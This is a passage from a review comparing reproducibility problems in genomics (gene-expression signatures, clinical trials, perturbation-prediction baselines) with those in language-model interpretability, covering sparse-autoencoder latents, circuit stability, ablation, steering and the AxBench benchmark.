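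### Locked tests and clinical trials

Biologists responded in part by checking the measurements. In the MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project, led by the US Food and Drug Administration, laboratories measured the same RNA samples on different commercial microarrays. In 2006, they reported that they largely agreed on which genes differed between samples, especially if they ranked genes by the size of the difference instead of by p-value alone, because with few repeated measurements a p-value depends heavily on an unreliable estimate of the noise.

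In the project's second phase, published in 2010, 36 teams built more than 30,000 models to predict 13 outcomes and tested them on data not used for training. The outcomes included patients' sex, which should be easy to predict from gene expression, and random labels, which should be impossible to predict. These controls tested whether a team's procedure could find a real signal and whether it produced false ones. Performance depended largely on the outcome and the team's skill, and many different methods did about equally well.

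After the Duke case, the Institute of Medicine recommended that researchers share their data and code, fix every step of a test before evaluating it, and then confirm the test on independent samples, if possible without knowing the patients' outcomes. The threshold that separates "sensitive" from "resistant" has to be fixed too. The Duke researchers had used different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumours, so they could not have been evaluating a single finished test.

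Some signatures passed much harder tests. Van 't Veer's 70 genes, which Ein-Dor and colleagues had shown to be one choice among many, became a commercial test called MammaPrint. The MINDACT trial, published in 2016, used it on 6,693 women with early breast cancer. About 1,550 of them were at high risk by doctors' usual criteria but at low risk by MammaPrint, and the researchers randomly chose which result would determine whether each was offered chemotherapy. After five years, about 95% of those who went without chemotherapy were alive with no distant spread of the cancer, only 1.5 percentage points fewer than among those who received it.

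Another test, Oncotype DX, uses 21 genes, almost none of which are in MammaPrint. In the TAILORx trial, published in 2018, 6,711 women with intermediate scores received hormone treatment either alone or with chemotherapy. After nine years, about 83% of those who had hormone treatment alone and 84% of those who had both were free of invasive disease, although some women aged 50 or younger seemed to benefit from chemotherapy. Gene lists that would not replicate can therefore still help many women avoid chemotherapy.

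The trials did not show that the genes cause cancer to spread or that the tests are interchangeable. A British comparison of five tests on 302 tumours, published in 2016, found that all five assigned the same risk category to only 39% of the tumours. *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same Biological Processes?* compared the functions of the genes in two lists and found significant agreement only for proliferation. Each test is useful because researchers fixed its formula and measured what happened to patients treated according to its results.

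### Latents from different training runs

Sparse autoencoders also have a replication problem. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same network, changing only the random starting weights, and looked for latents that closely matched between autoencoders. In autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared. They found the same problem in several layers of three language models. Top-k autoencoders were less consistent than those with the standard activity penalty, even at similar levels of sparsity.

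The gene lists differed because each study had different patients, but these autoencoders were trained on the same data, so more text alone may not make their features agree. A sparse decomposition is unique only under conditions that real autoencoders rarely meet, so training can produce different solutions that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

One possible interpretation of the unshared 70% is that the network has more features than one autoencoder can hold, and each run finds a different selection. Ecologists use a similar idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish from one catch and measuring what share of the next catch is marked. If every feature were equally easy to find, an overlap of 30% would imply about 131,000 / 0.3, or roughly 440,000 features. Combining the latents from many runs would then eventually give a nearly complete list.

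Alternatively, different runs may divide the same activations differently. One autoencoder might have a latent for each day of the week, while another has a single latent for Saturday and Sunday. If the directions for the two days are perpendicular, the weekend latent has a cosine similarity of only about 0.7 with each, so researchers using a strict similarity threshold would count it as new. Combining more runs would then keep adding new divisions without revealing new features. Researchers can check for this by trying to rebuild an unmatched latent in one autoencoder from a few latents in another.

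Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the latents as a useful way to decompose the activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. The distinction matters most when a researcher looks for a latent and does not find it. If each run had an independent 30% chance of including a particular rare feature, five runs would all miss it 17% of the time.

Shared latents can still be wrong. An autoencoder that always started from the same weights would learn the same latents on every run, whether or not they were correct. Batch effects are also highly repeatable, since anyone who reanalysed the four-gene table would find the same difference between Monday and Tuesday. A less stable design can even be more accurate. The top-k design was less consistent between runs in Paulo and Belrose's study, but recovered planted features best in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

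### How stable are circuits?

A circuit is a set of model components, and connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour. The components are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and the connections are called edges. To measure an edge's importance, researchers run the model on an input, replace the signal along that edge with its value from an altered input, and record how much the output changes. They average this change over many inputs and keep the most important edges.

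Doing this for every edge is slow, so most researchers approximate it by multiplying the change in the signal by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes. This can be inaccurate for large changes. If the output is *m*² and the signal *m* falls from 3 to 1, the output falls by 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the approximation gives a fall of 12. Integrated gradients improves on this by using the average gradient between the two values, which is 4 here and gives the correct fall of 8.

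Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much these scores and the resulting circuits vary. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across inputs was typically about half the mean. With the simple gradient approximation, it was often larger than the mean.

An average can be reliable even when inputs vary widely. With 100 independent inputs, a standard deviation as large as the mean gives a standard error of only 10% of the mean. But a circuit either includes or excludes each edge, so a small error can add or remove any edge near the cutoff. This probably helps explain why circuits are unstable, just as it does for gene lists.

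Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number in either. They resampled the inputs 100 times, with repeats, and found a circuit each time. Across three models and three simple language tasks, the average index was 0.56. For circuits of equal size, this means sharing about 72% of their edges. The agreement between gene lists was much lower:

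| Study | What changed | Approximate share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Ein-Dor and colleagues, 70 genes | Resampled patients | 17% |
| Kim, 100 genes | Random sets of 600 patients | 17% |
| Paulo and Belrose, 131,000 latents | Random starting weights | 30% |
| Méloux and colleagues, circuits | Resampled inputs | 72% |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because two latents can match approximately but two genes are either the same or not. Resampling may also exaggerate the instability of circuits. When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead, the average Jaccard index rose to 0.79. Resampling is supposed to imitate the random variation between such datasets, so the gap needs an explanation, such as a difference in dataset size or an effect of repeated inputs.

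Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is at least 0.8. The gene lists in Ein-Dor and colleagues' study would score about 0.1, yet one of them led to a useful medical test. A stability threshold makes more sense for a claim that particular edges perform a task than for a claim that a circuit predicts the model's behaviour.

The choice of method had even larger effects than the data. Méloux and colleagues compared seven settings on a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a date range with a later year. The settings differed in how they approximated scores, averaged them or replaced signals. One setting gave a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10, with only three edges in common. Yet the two circuits matched the full model about equally well, each giving a different answer from it on about 20% of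 inputs. They could be alternative descriptions of the same behaviour.

The differences between circuits on the other two tasks have a simpler explanation: the circuits described the model's behaviour poorly. On a task that required the model to identify the right person in a sentence, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. On subject-verb agreement, they disagreed with it on about 75%. Differences between such poor descriptions are no evidence that the model's behaviour has several good explanations.

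### Many circuits for one computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether different circuits perform different computations in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They had five Pythia models continue sequences such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The task was the same in all five conditions, but the tokens differed. In four conditions they came from a single frequency band, ranging from rare to common in the models' training data, and in the fifth they came from a mixture of all frequencies. The researchers ran three searches for each model and condition and found 75 circuits.

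The circuits for copying tokens differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. Much of this apparent specialisation came from the search, since repeated searches within the same band also gave different circuits. Edges found with only one band helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal values from one band could also replace those from another.

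This can happen when a network has several routes for the same information, as with nodes A and B in the earlier example. The search removes edges one at a time, so a tiny difference in the inputs can determine which route it keeps.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and using memorised pairs. In six of these networks, switching off components confirmed that the rules relied on different parts, and the circuit search correctly found differences in both structure and function. For the copying task, the researchers could still have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about one to three percentage points, or specialisation inside individual components.

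They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides these differences. Many researchers keep every outgoing edge from each component in a circuit, not just the edges the search selected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra edges can make two different circuits both seem to work well, even if the selected edges alone would fail.

Disagreement between circuits is therefore a problem for some claims but not others. If two circuits work equally well on each other's inputs, and still match the model when researchers change its internal values, either can be a fair description of the computation. It would be a mistake to call one of them *the* circuit, or to treat an edge as unimportant because that circuit lacks it. If the two circuits predict different model behavior after an intervention, at least one is wrong.

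### Reporting only the successes

Readers can judge how well an explanation replicates only if researchers report its failures. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) examined 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025 that used interpretable machine learning, such as methods for finding which letters of a DNA sequence influenced a network's prediction. A language model extracted information from each paper. On the 100 papers that people also checked, its answers agreed with theirs 98% of the time.

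About 86% of the papers used only one interpretation method. Nearly half checked their interpretations by visual inspection, and fewer than 3% tested them in laboratory experiments. Most described one to three cases in which the interpretation matched known biology, and typically did not report how many other cases the researchers had examined or whether any had failed.

Zhou and colleagues then tested five interpretation methods on three models that predicted where five transcription factors attach to DNA. They compared the 20 positions in a sequence that each pair of methods ranked as most important, and the average Jaccard index was never above 0.5. This does not show which method was wrong, or whether the methods were measuring slightly different things. But the attachment sites were known from experiments, so they could also check the methods against those sites. All five methods did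 reasonably well for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive site. For two others, SP1 and TBP, the regions the methods highlighted rarely overlapped with the true sites at all.

Even a method that usually fails can produce convincing examples. The SP1 dataset contained 1,808 sequences with known sites. If a method found the right site in only 5% of them, a researcher would still have about 90 successes from which to choose the three examples that a typical paper shows.

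## Interventions and simple baselines

A pattern can appear in every new dataset without revealing what causes it. If genes A and B rise and fall together in thousands of samples, A may activate B, B may activate A, or a third gene may activate both. More samples would only make the estimate of the correlation more precise. Biologists can distinguish some of these possibilities by switching A off. If B then falls, A acts on B, directly or through other genes.

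Interpretability researchers can easily intervene on any part of a network. This may help them avoid many of the mistakes that biologists made with correlations, although interventions can also mislead.

### Pooled perturbation screens

Geneticists traditionally studied mutants one gene at a time, but a pooled screen covers hundreds or thousands of genes in one experiment. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* describes a common type, Perturb-seq, which combines such a screen with single-cell RNA sequencing. Typically, viruses carry guide molecules into a dish of cells, and each guide directs the gene-editing system CRISPR to one gene. Sequencing then shows which guide a cell received and how active each of its genes is. To measure a gene's effect, researchers average the measurements from cells with its guide and subtract the average from control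 cells, whose guides have no target.

The GEARS paper used two screens with 1,543 and 1,092 perturbations. Each measured over 170,000 cells, or very roughly 110 and 160 per perturbation. Some screens delete genes or increase their expression. In *Behind the Data of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, Roohani, Dobin and colleagues explain that they instead chose CRISPR interference, which reduces a gene's expression without cutting the DNA.

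Pooling also protects against batch effects. Perturbed and control cells grow in the same dish, and each cell receives its guide largely at random, so a warm day or a new delivery of chemicals affects both groups alike.

### Removing, replacing and steering

Interpretability researchers commonly use four interventions. Suppose a latent has the direction *d* and the value *z* on some token, where the layer's activations are *x*:

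| Intervention | New activations | Effect on the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | x − zd | Removes its contribution |
| Mean ablation | x + (m − z)d | Replaces its value with an average, m |
| Patching | x + (z′ − z)d | Replaces its value with z′, from another input |
| Steering | x + sd | Pushes the activations along its direction by s |

For example, a researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and replace one component's value with its value from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the model uses that component's information about the country.

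The effect of ablating an activation depends on the value that replaces it. Setting a model's few huge activations to zero ruins its predictions, but setting them to their averages does almost no damage. A researcher who tried only zero ablation could wrongly conclude that these activations carry vital information about the text.

### Present, used and needed

Interventions can show whether a model uses information that a probe has found. In a minimal example from Guo and colleagues, two coordinates always have the same value, and the output equals the second one. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing that coordinate alone has no effect. More ordinary text would not reveal this, because the two coordinates never differ there.

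Knowing that a component matters is still not the same as knowing what it does. This distinction is central to the paper by Hu and colleagues, published in November 2026, which sets out a logic for drawing conclusions about mechanisms. They start from the warning that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and add five principles:

1. Treat the choice of neuron, latent or circuit as a hypothesis.
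2. Check whether the model uses the information found there.
3. Find out what the component does, as well as whether it matters.
4. Work out how the components depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and training runs, and reconsider the original choice.

The fifth principle is relevant to the poor replication of latents. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual latents can change between training runs while the subspace they occupy stays much the same. When this happens, it may be better to explain the subspace than any single latent.

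Their example for the third principle comes from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs circuits that receive signals from the region, so its immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. Ablating part of a neural network resembles sudden silencing because the remaining weights have no chance to adapt. Cells in a perturbation screen usually have days to adjust, so their response includes any compensation.

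Redundancy causes the opposite error. In the earlier network with nodes A and B, either node can produce the correct output, so ablating one has no effect. Neuroscientists studying how mice plan movements had to rule out a similar mistake. Activity in the relevant brain area soon recovered after they briefly silenced it in one half of the brain, but silencing it in both halves prevented recovery before the mouse had to respond. Hu and colleagues conclude that each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

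Geneticists also know of pairs of genes where a cell survives losing either one but not both. Testing every pair is rarely possible, because 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs and 16,384 latents form about 134 million. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing, particularly since later attention heads can partly compensate for the loss of earlier ones.

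### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered a Gemma 2 model with a latent that fires on the word "primary". Moderate steering made little difference, and strong steering made the model repeat "school" over and over. A latent for hair worked better. At a suitable strength, the model continued a story by describing a girl whose hair was a mess, but at a higher strength it just repeated "hair".

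Guo and colleagues measured how much of the push from steering lay outside the directions in which activations varied across similar prompts. Typically, almost all of it did. However, each group contained at most 11 prompts, whose activations can differ along at most ten independent directions out of thousands, so almost any push would lie mostly outside them. The result shows that one could not predict the effect of steering from these prompts alone, but the model might well produce similar activations on other text.

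Their tests at different steering strengths are more informative. When the steering was weak, the gradient predicted the change in output almost exactly. When it matched the latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the change in nearly all cases. At five times that level, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. A behaviour that appears only under such strong steering may be better evidence of how the model breaks down than of how it normally works.

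### Effects that many disturbances share

Even with control cells, the results of a perturbation screen can be misleading. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) analyzed a large screen of RPE1 cells, a human cell line, and found 46% of perturbed cells in G1, the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of control cells. They attribute the difference to chromosome damage, which many different perturbations cause and which makes these cells stop dividing. A biologist who compared one perturbation with the controls could conclude that the targeted gene regulates cell division. Comparing it with other perturbations would show that the effect is common.

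Steering could mislead in the same way, though this is only an analogy. Suppose steering with a latent thought to represent deception raises a model's share of false answers from 10% to 25%. If steering with equal strength in random directions raises it to 22%, only three of those 15 percentage points are specific to the latent.

Random directions may be too weak a baseline, because later layers may hardly respond to most of them. Other latents from the same layer are a stricter baseline. In the ablation experiment described earlier, Liu and Deng paired each chosen latent with another that fired at the same position and had the same size. Removing the chosen latents typically changed the score of their top word by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the paired latents. That gap is too large for a generic disturbance to explain. But Liu and Deng measured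 only the score of the word that the chosen latent should affect, so the result does not show how much else changed.

### Do discovery scores predict interventions?

Researchers often choose latents whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then use them to change that behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested this practice in October 2026 with four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting numbers. They chose latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755.

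They compared two predictions of what an intervention would do. One came from a regression of the output on the latent's direction across prompts, which uses correlations alone. The other, called attribution, uses the same gradient approximation as most circuit searches:

attribution = average of Δ · ∇F

Here Δ is the change that the intervention makes to the activations on one prompt, and ∇F is the gradient of the output.

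For latents with large regression coefficients, the regression typically overstated the effect of a small change to the latent by a factor of about 130 to 400, depending on the model. When Guo and colleagues ablated single latents, attribution correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases where the output changed, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression.

Those last figures are below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The regression used only the last token of each prompt, and many of the latents fired only on earlier tokens. A regression on activations averaged over all tokens mostly fixed this problem but still exaggerated the effects.

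The difference also affected which latents ranked first. Attribution ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task. Ranking by a statistical test of each latent's importance did so in three, and ranking by the size of the regression coefficient did so in one.

Gradients measure the response to small changes, so they should predict the effects of small pushes well. The ablations and larger pushes are therefore more convincing tests. Even in those tests, Guo and colleagues looked for large effects on the probability of the answer, which a latent can have by disrupting the model generally. Attribution helps researchers find latents that matter for an output, but they still need the comparisons described above to show that the effect is specific.

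### Predicting the effects of gene perturbations

Null comparisons, such as the partly frozen autoencoders, test whether chance or arbitrary structure could explain a method's score. Researchers also need to know whether a much simpler method would perform as well.

Biologists recently faced this question with deep learning models that predict the results of perturbations nobody has tried. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven of these models. Five were foundation models, which researchers train on measurements of huge numbers of cells and then adapt to a task.

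In the first test, the data came from cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline simply added up the two separate effects:

prediction for A and B = expression with A + expression with B − expression in control cells

If turning up A raises a gene's expression from 5 to 7 and turning up B raises it from 5 to 6, adding the two changes gives a prediction of 8 for turning up both. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula. The formula can't predict genetic interactions, where the effect of a pair differs from the sum, so the deep models should have been able to do better there. None of them identified interactions more accurately than a baseline that predicted no change from the control cells.

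In the second test, the models had to predict the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in the training data. None consistently beat a baseline that predicted the average of all the training perturbations for every gene. The most accurate method was a linear model that had learned from perturbations in a different cell line. Learning from large collections of unperturbed cells helped much less, which fits the view that correlations are poor predictors of the effects of interventions.

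Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely. But they used only four datasets, all of which they describe as coming from cancer cell lines. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, reached a similar conclusion about simple baselines in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

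### The dispute over metrics

The average does so well partly because perturbations share effects. A common metric is the correlation, across genes, between predicted and actual changes from control cells. Suppose a shared response accounts for 80% of the variance in these changes, and the rest is specific to each perturbation. Predicting only the shared response gives a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, without knowing which gene the experimenters targeted.

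Viñas Torné and colleagues found that simply predicting the average perturbed cell outperformed three established models on this metric in all ten datasets. They propose measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from control cells, which removes the shared response. By their measures, some models partly recovered the effects of groups of related genes, though predicting unseen perturbations remained hard.

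Other researchers blame the metrics more than the models. *Diversity by Design* (2025) warns that metrics can reward uninformative averages. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* argues that this explains most of the negative results. The objection is reasonable for the second test by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, where the baseline gave the same answer for every gene, but less convincing for the first, where the additive formula gives a different prediction for each pair.

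*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) calls the debate ill-posed because benchmarks mix easy and hard cases. Across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations, leaving little for a better model to improve.

In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a linear baseline beat every deep model tested on one large screen. The best deep model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.207 with the actual changes. A method that copied the responses of similar known perturbations scored 0.211, and it scored 0.592 when the researchers used the true responses to find the most similar perturbations. The higher score is an optimistic limit because it uses the answers, but it suggests that the training data contain useful information that the models don't capture.

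More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions to a public contest in 2025, which also had mixed results. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all metrics. The winners combined deep learning with classical statistics. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question open and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use.

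Researchers deciding which experiments to run may care less about a model's average accuracy than about which of its predictions to trust. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* that one leading model was less accurate when the true response was less similar to those in its training data. The distance between a prediction and the nearest training response was a good guide to the prediction's accuracy, and users can calculate this distance without doing the experiment.

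### AxBench

Interpretability methods have also been tested against simple baselines. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared ways of detecting a concept in text and of steering a model to write about it. The concepts came from existing descriptions of latents, 500 for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, so each concept supposedly had its own latent.

One of the simplest methods, difference in means, needs only labelled examples:

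direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Another language model wrote the examples, 144 for each concept. To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the models ordinary instructions and had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating made the combined score zero. They chose the steering strength for each concept using half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

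The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
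| Largest principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention the concept steered it far better than changing its activations did. Difference in means also steered better than the latents, but not every simple method did. A method that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer well. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst at steering, and choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering.

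A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, almost the same as the latents chosen with labels. Detecting these concepts therefore required little understanding of the text. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor scores of the original latents partly to their automated descriptions, which often focus on single words. A latent with a wrong description gets a low score because it is tested on the wrong concept.

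The simple methods are also cheaper. The examples for one concept cost less than a cent. In a commentary on Stanford's website, one of AxBench's creators estimates that training the public collection of autoencoders used in the benchmark cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing. However, that collection covers many layers and models, and researchers can use it to find candidate concepts they had not thought to look for, whereas difference in means requires them to choose a concept in advance.

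### Choosing better latents

Arad and colleagues responded that Wu and colleagues had chosen the wrong latents. They distinguish input latents, which detect patterns in the text, from output latents, which make particular words more likely. A latent rarely does both. They find output latents by strengthening each latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measuring whether the words associated with its direction become more likely.

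At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, steering scored 0.546 with only the strongest output latents and 0.293 without this filter, compared with 0.191 in AxBench. At layer 31, the scores were 0.470 with the filter, 0.387 without it, and 0.140 in AxBench. About three-quarters of the improvement over AxBench at layer 31 came from something other than the filter, such as a different steering procedure. The filter removes latents that steer badly, along with their concepts, so the filtered scores do not show how well the method would work for a concept chosen in advance.

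In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) tried to solve the labelling problem instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they looked for a tag that matched the posts on which it often fired, and they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each website. Steering with these latents came close to the AxBench score for LoRA but was still worse than prompting. The method also worked at a layer they had not used to develop it.

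This shows that some latents steer much better than AxBench suggested, but the comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, so they were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used a single steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept, so a shared strength does not explain the difference. The method also did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

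Dropping the output test hardly reduced the scores of Jørgensen and Hansen's latents, so latents that match a topic very closely may often influence it too, even if correlation is a poor guide across latents in general. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores did not work best. Latents whose directions resembled that of a probe steered about equally well, which suggests that when a concept has split into several latents, researchers should use them together.

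Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as controlled damage to a model and consider it less useful in products than in research, where researchers can use it to test whether a latent's label is right. For that test, a latent has to affect the labelled topic more than comparable latents do, but it does not have to outperform prompting.

### Probes on latents

Autoencoders might still help with classification when training data are poor, because a few meaningful latents could be easier to learn from than thousands of raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they trained a probe on the latents that differed most between the two classes and compared it with five standard methods trained on the raw activations.

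Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data, since picking the best of several autoencoders on the test data would have favoured autoencoders unfairly. They then compared the test scores of a researcher who could use latents with those of one who couldn't. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher with latents chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. An extra method can lower test scores if it sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

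Latents also gave no average advantage when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. The researchers then compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression after flipping some of the training labels, or after changing the test texts by translating them or altering names. The latents again did no better overall. This may be partly because autoencoders reconstruct their inputs imperfectly, and a probe on latents cannot use information that the encoder has discarded.

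The latents did help explain one failure. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, including one whose description was about scientific experiments. Removing the less relevant latents slightly improved the probe's results on the altered texts. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find misleading patterns and poor labels in their datasets, but improved versions of the standard methods gave similar results.
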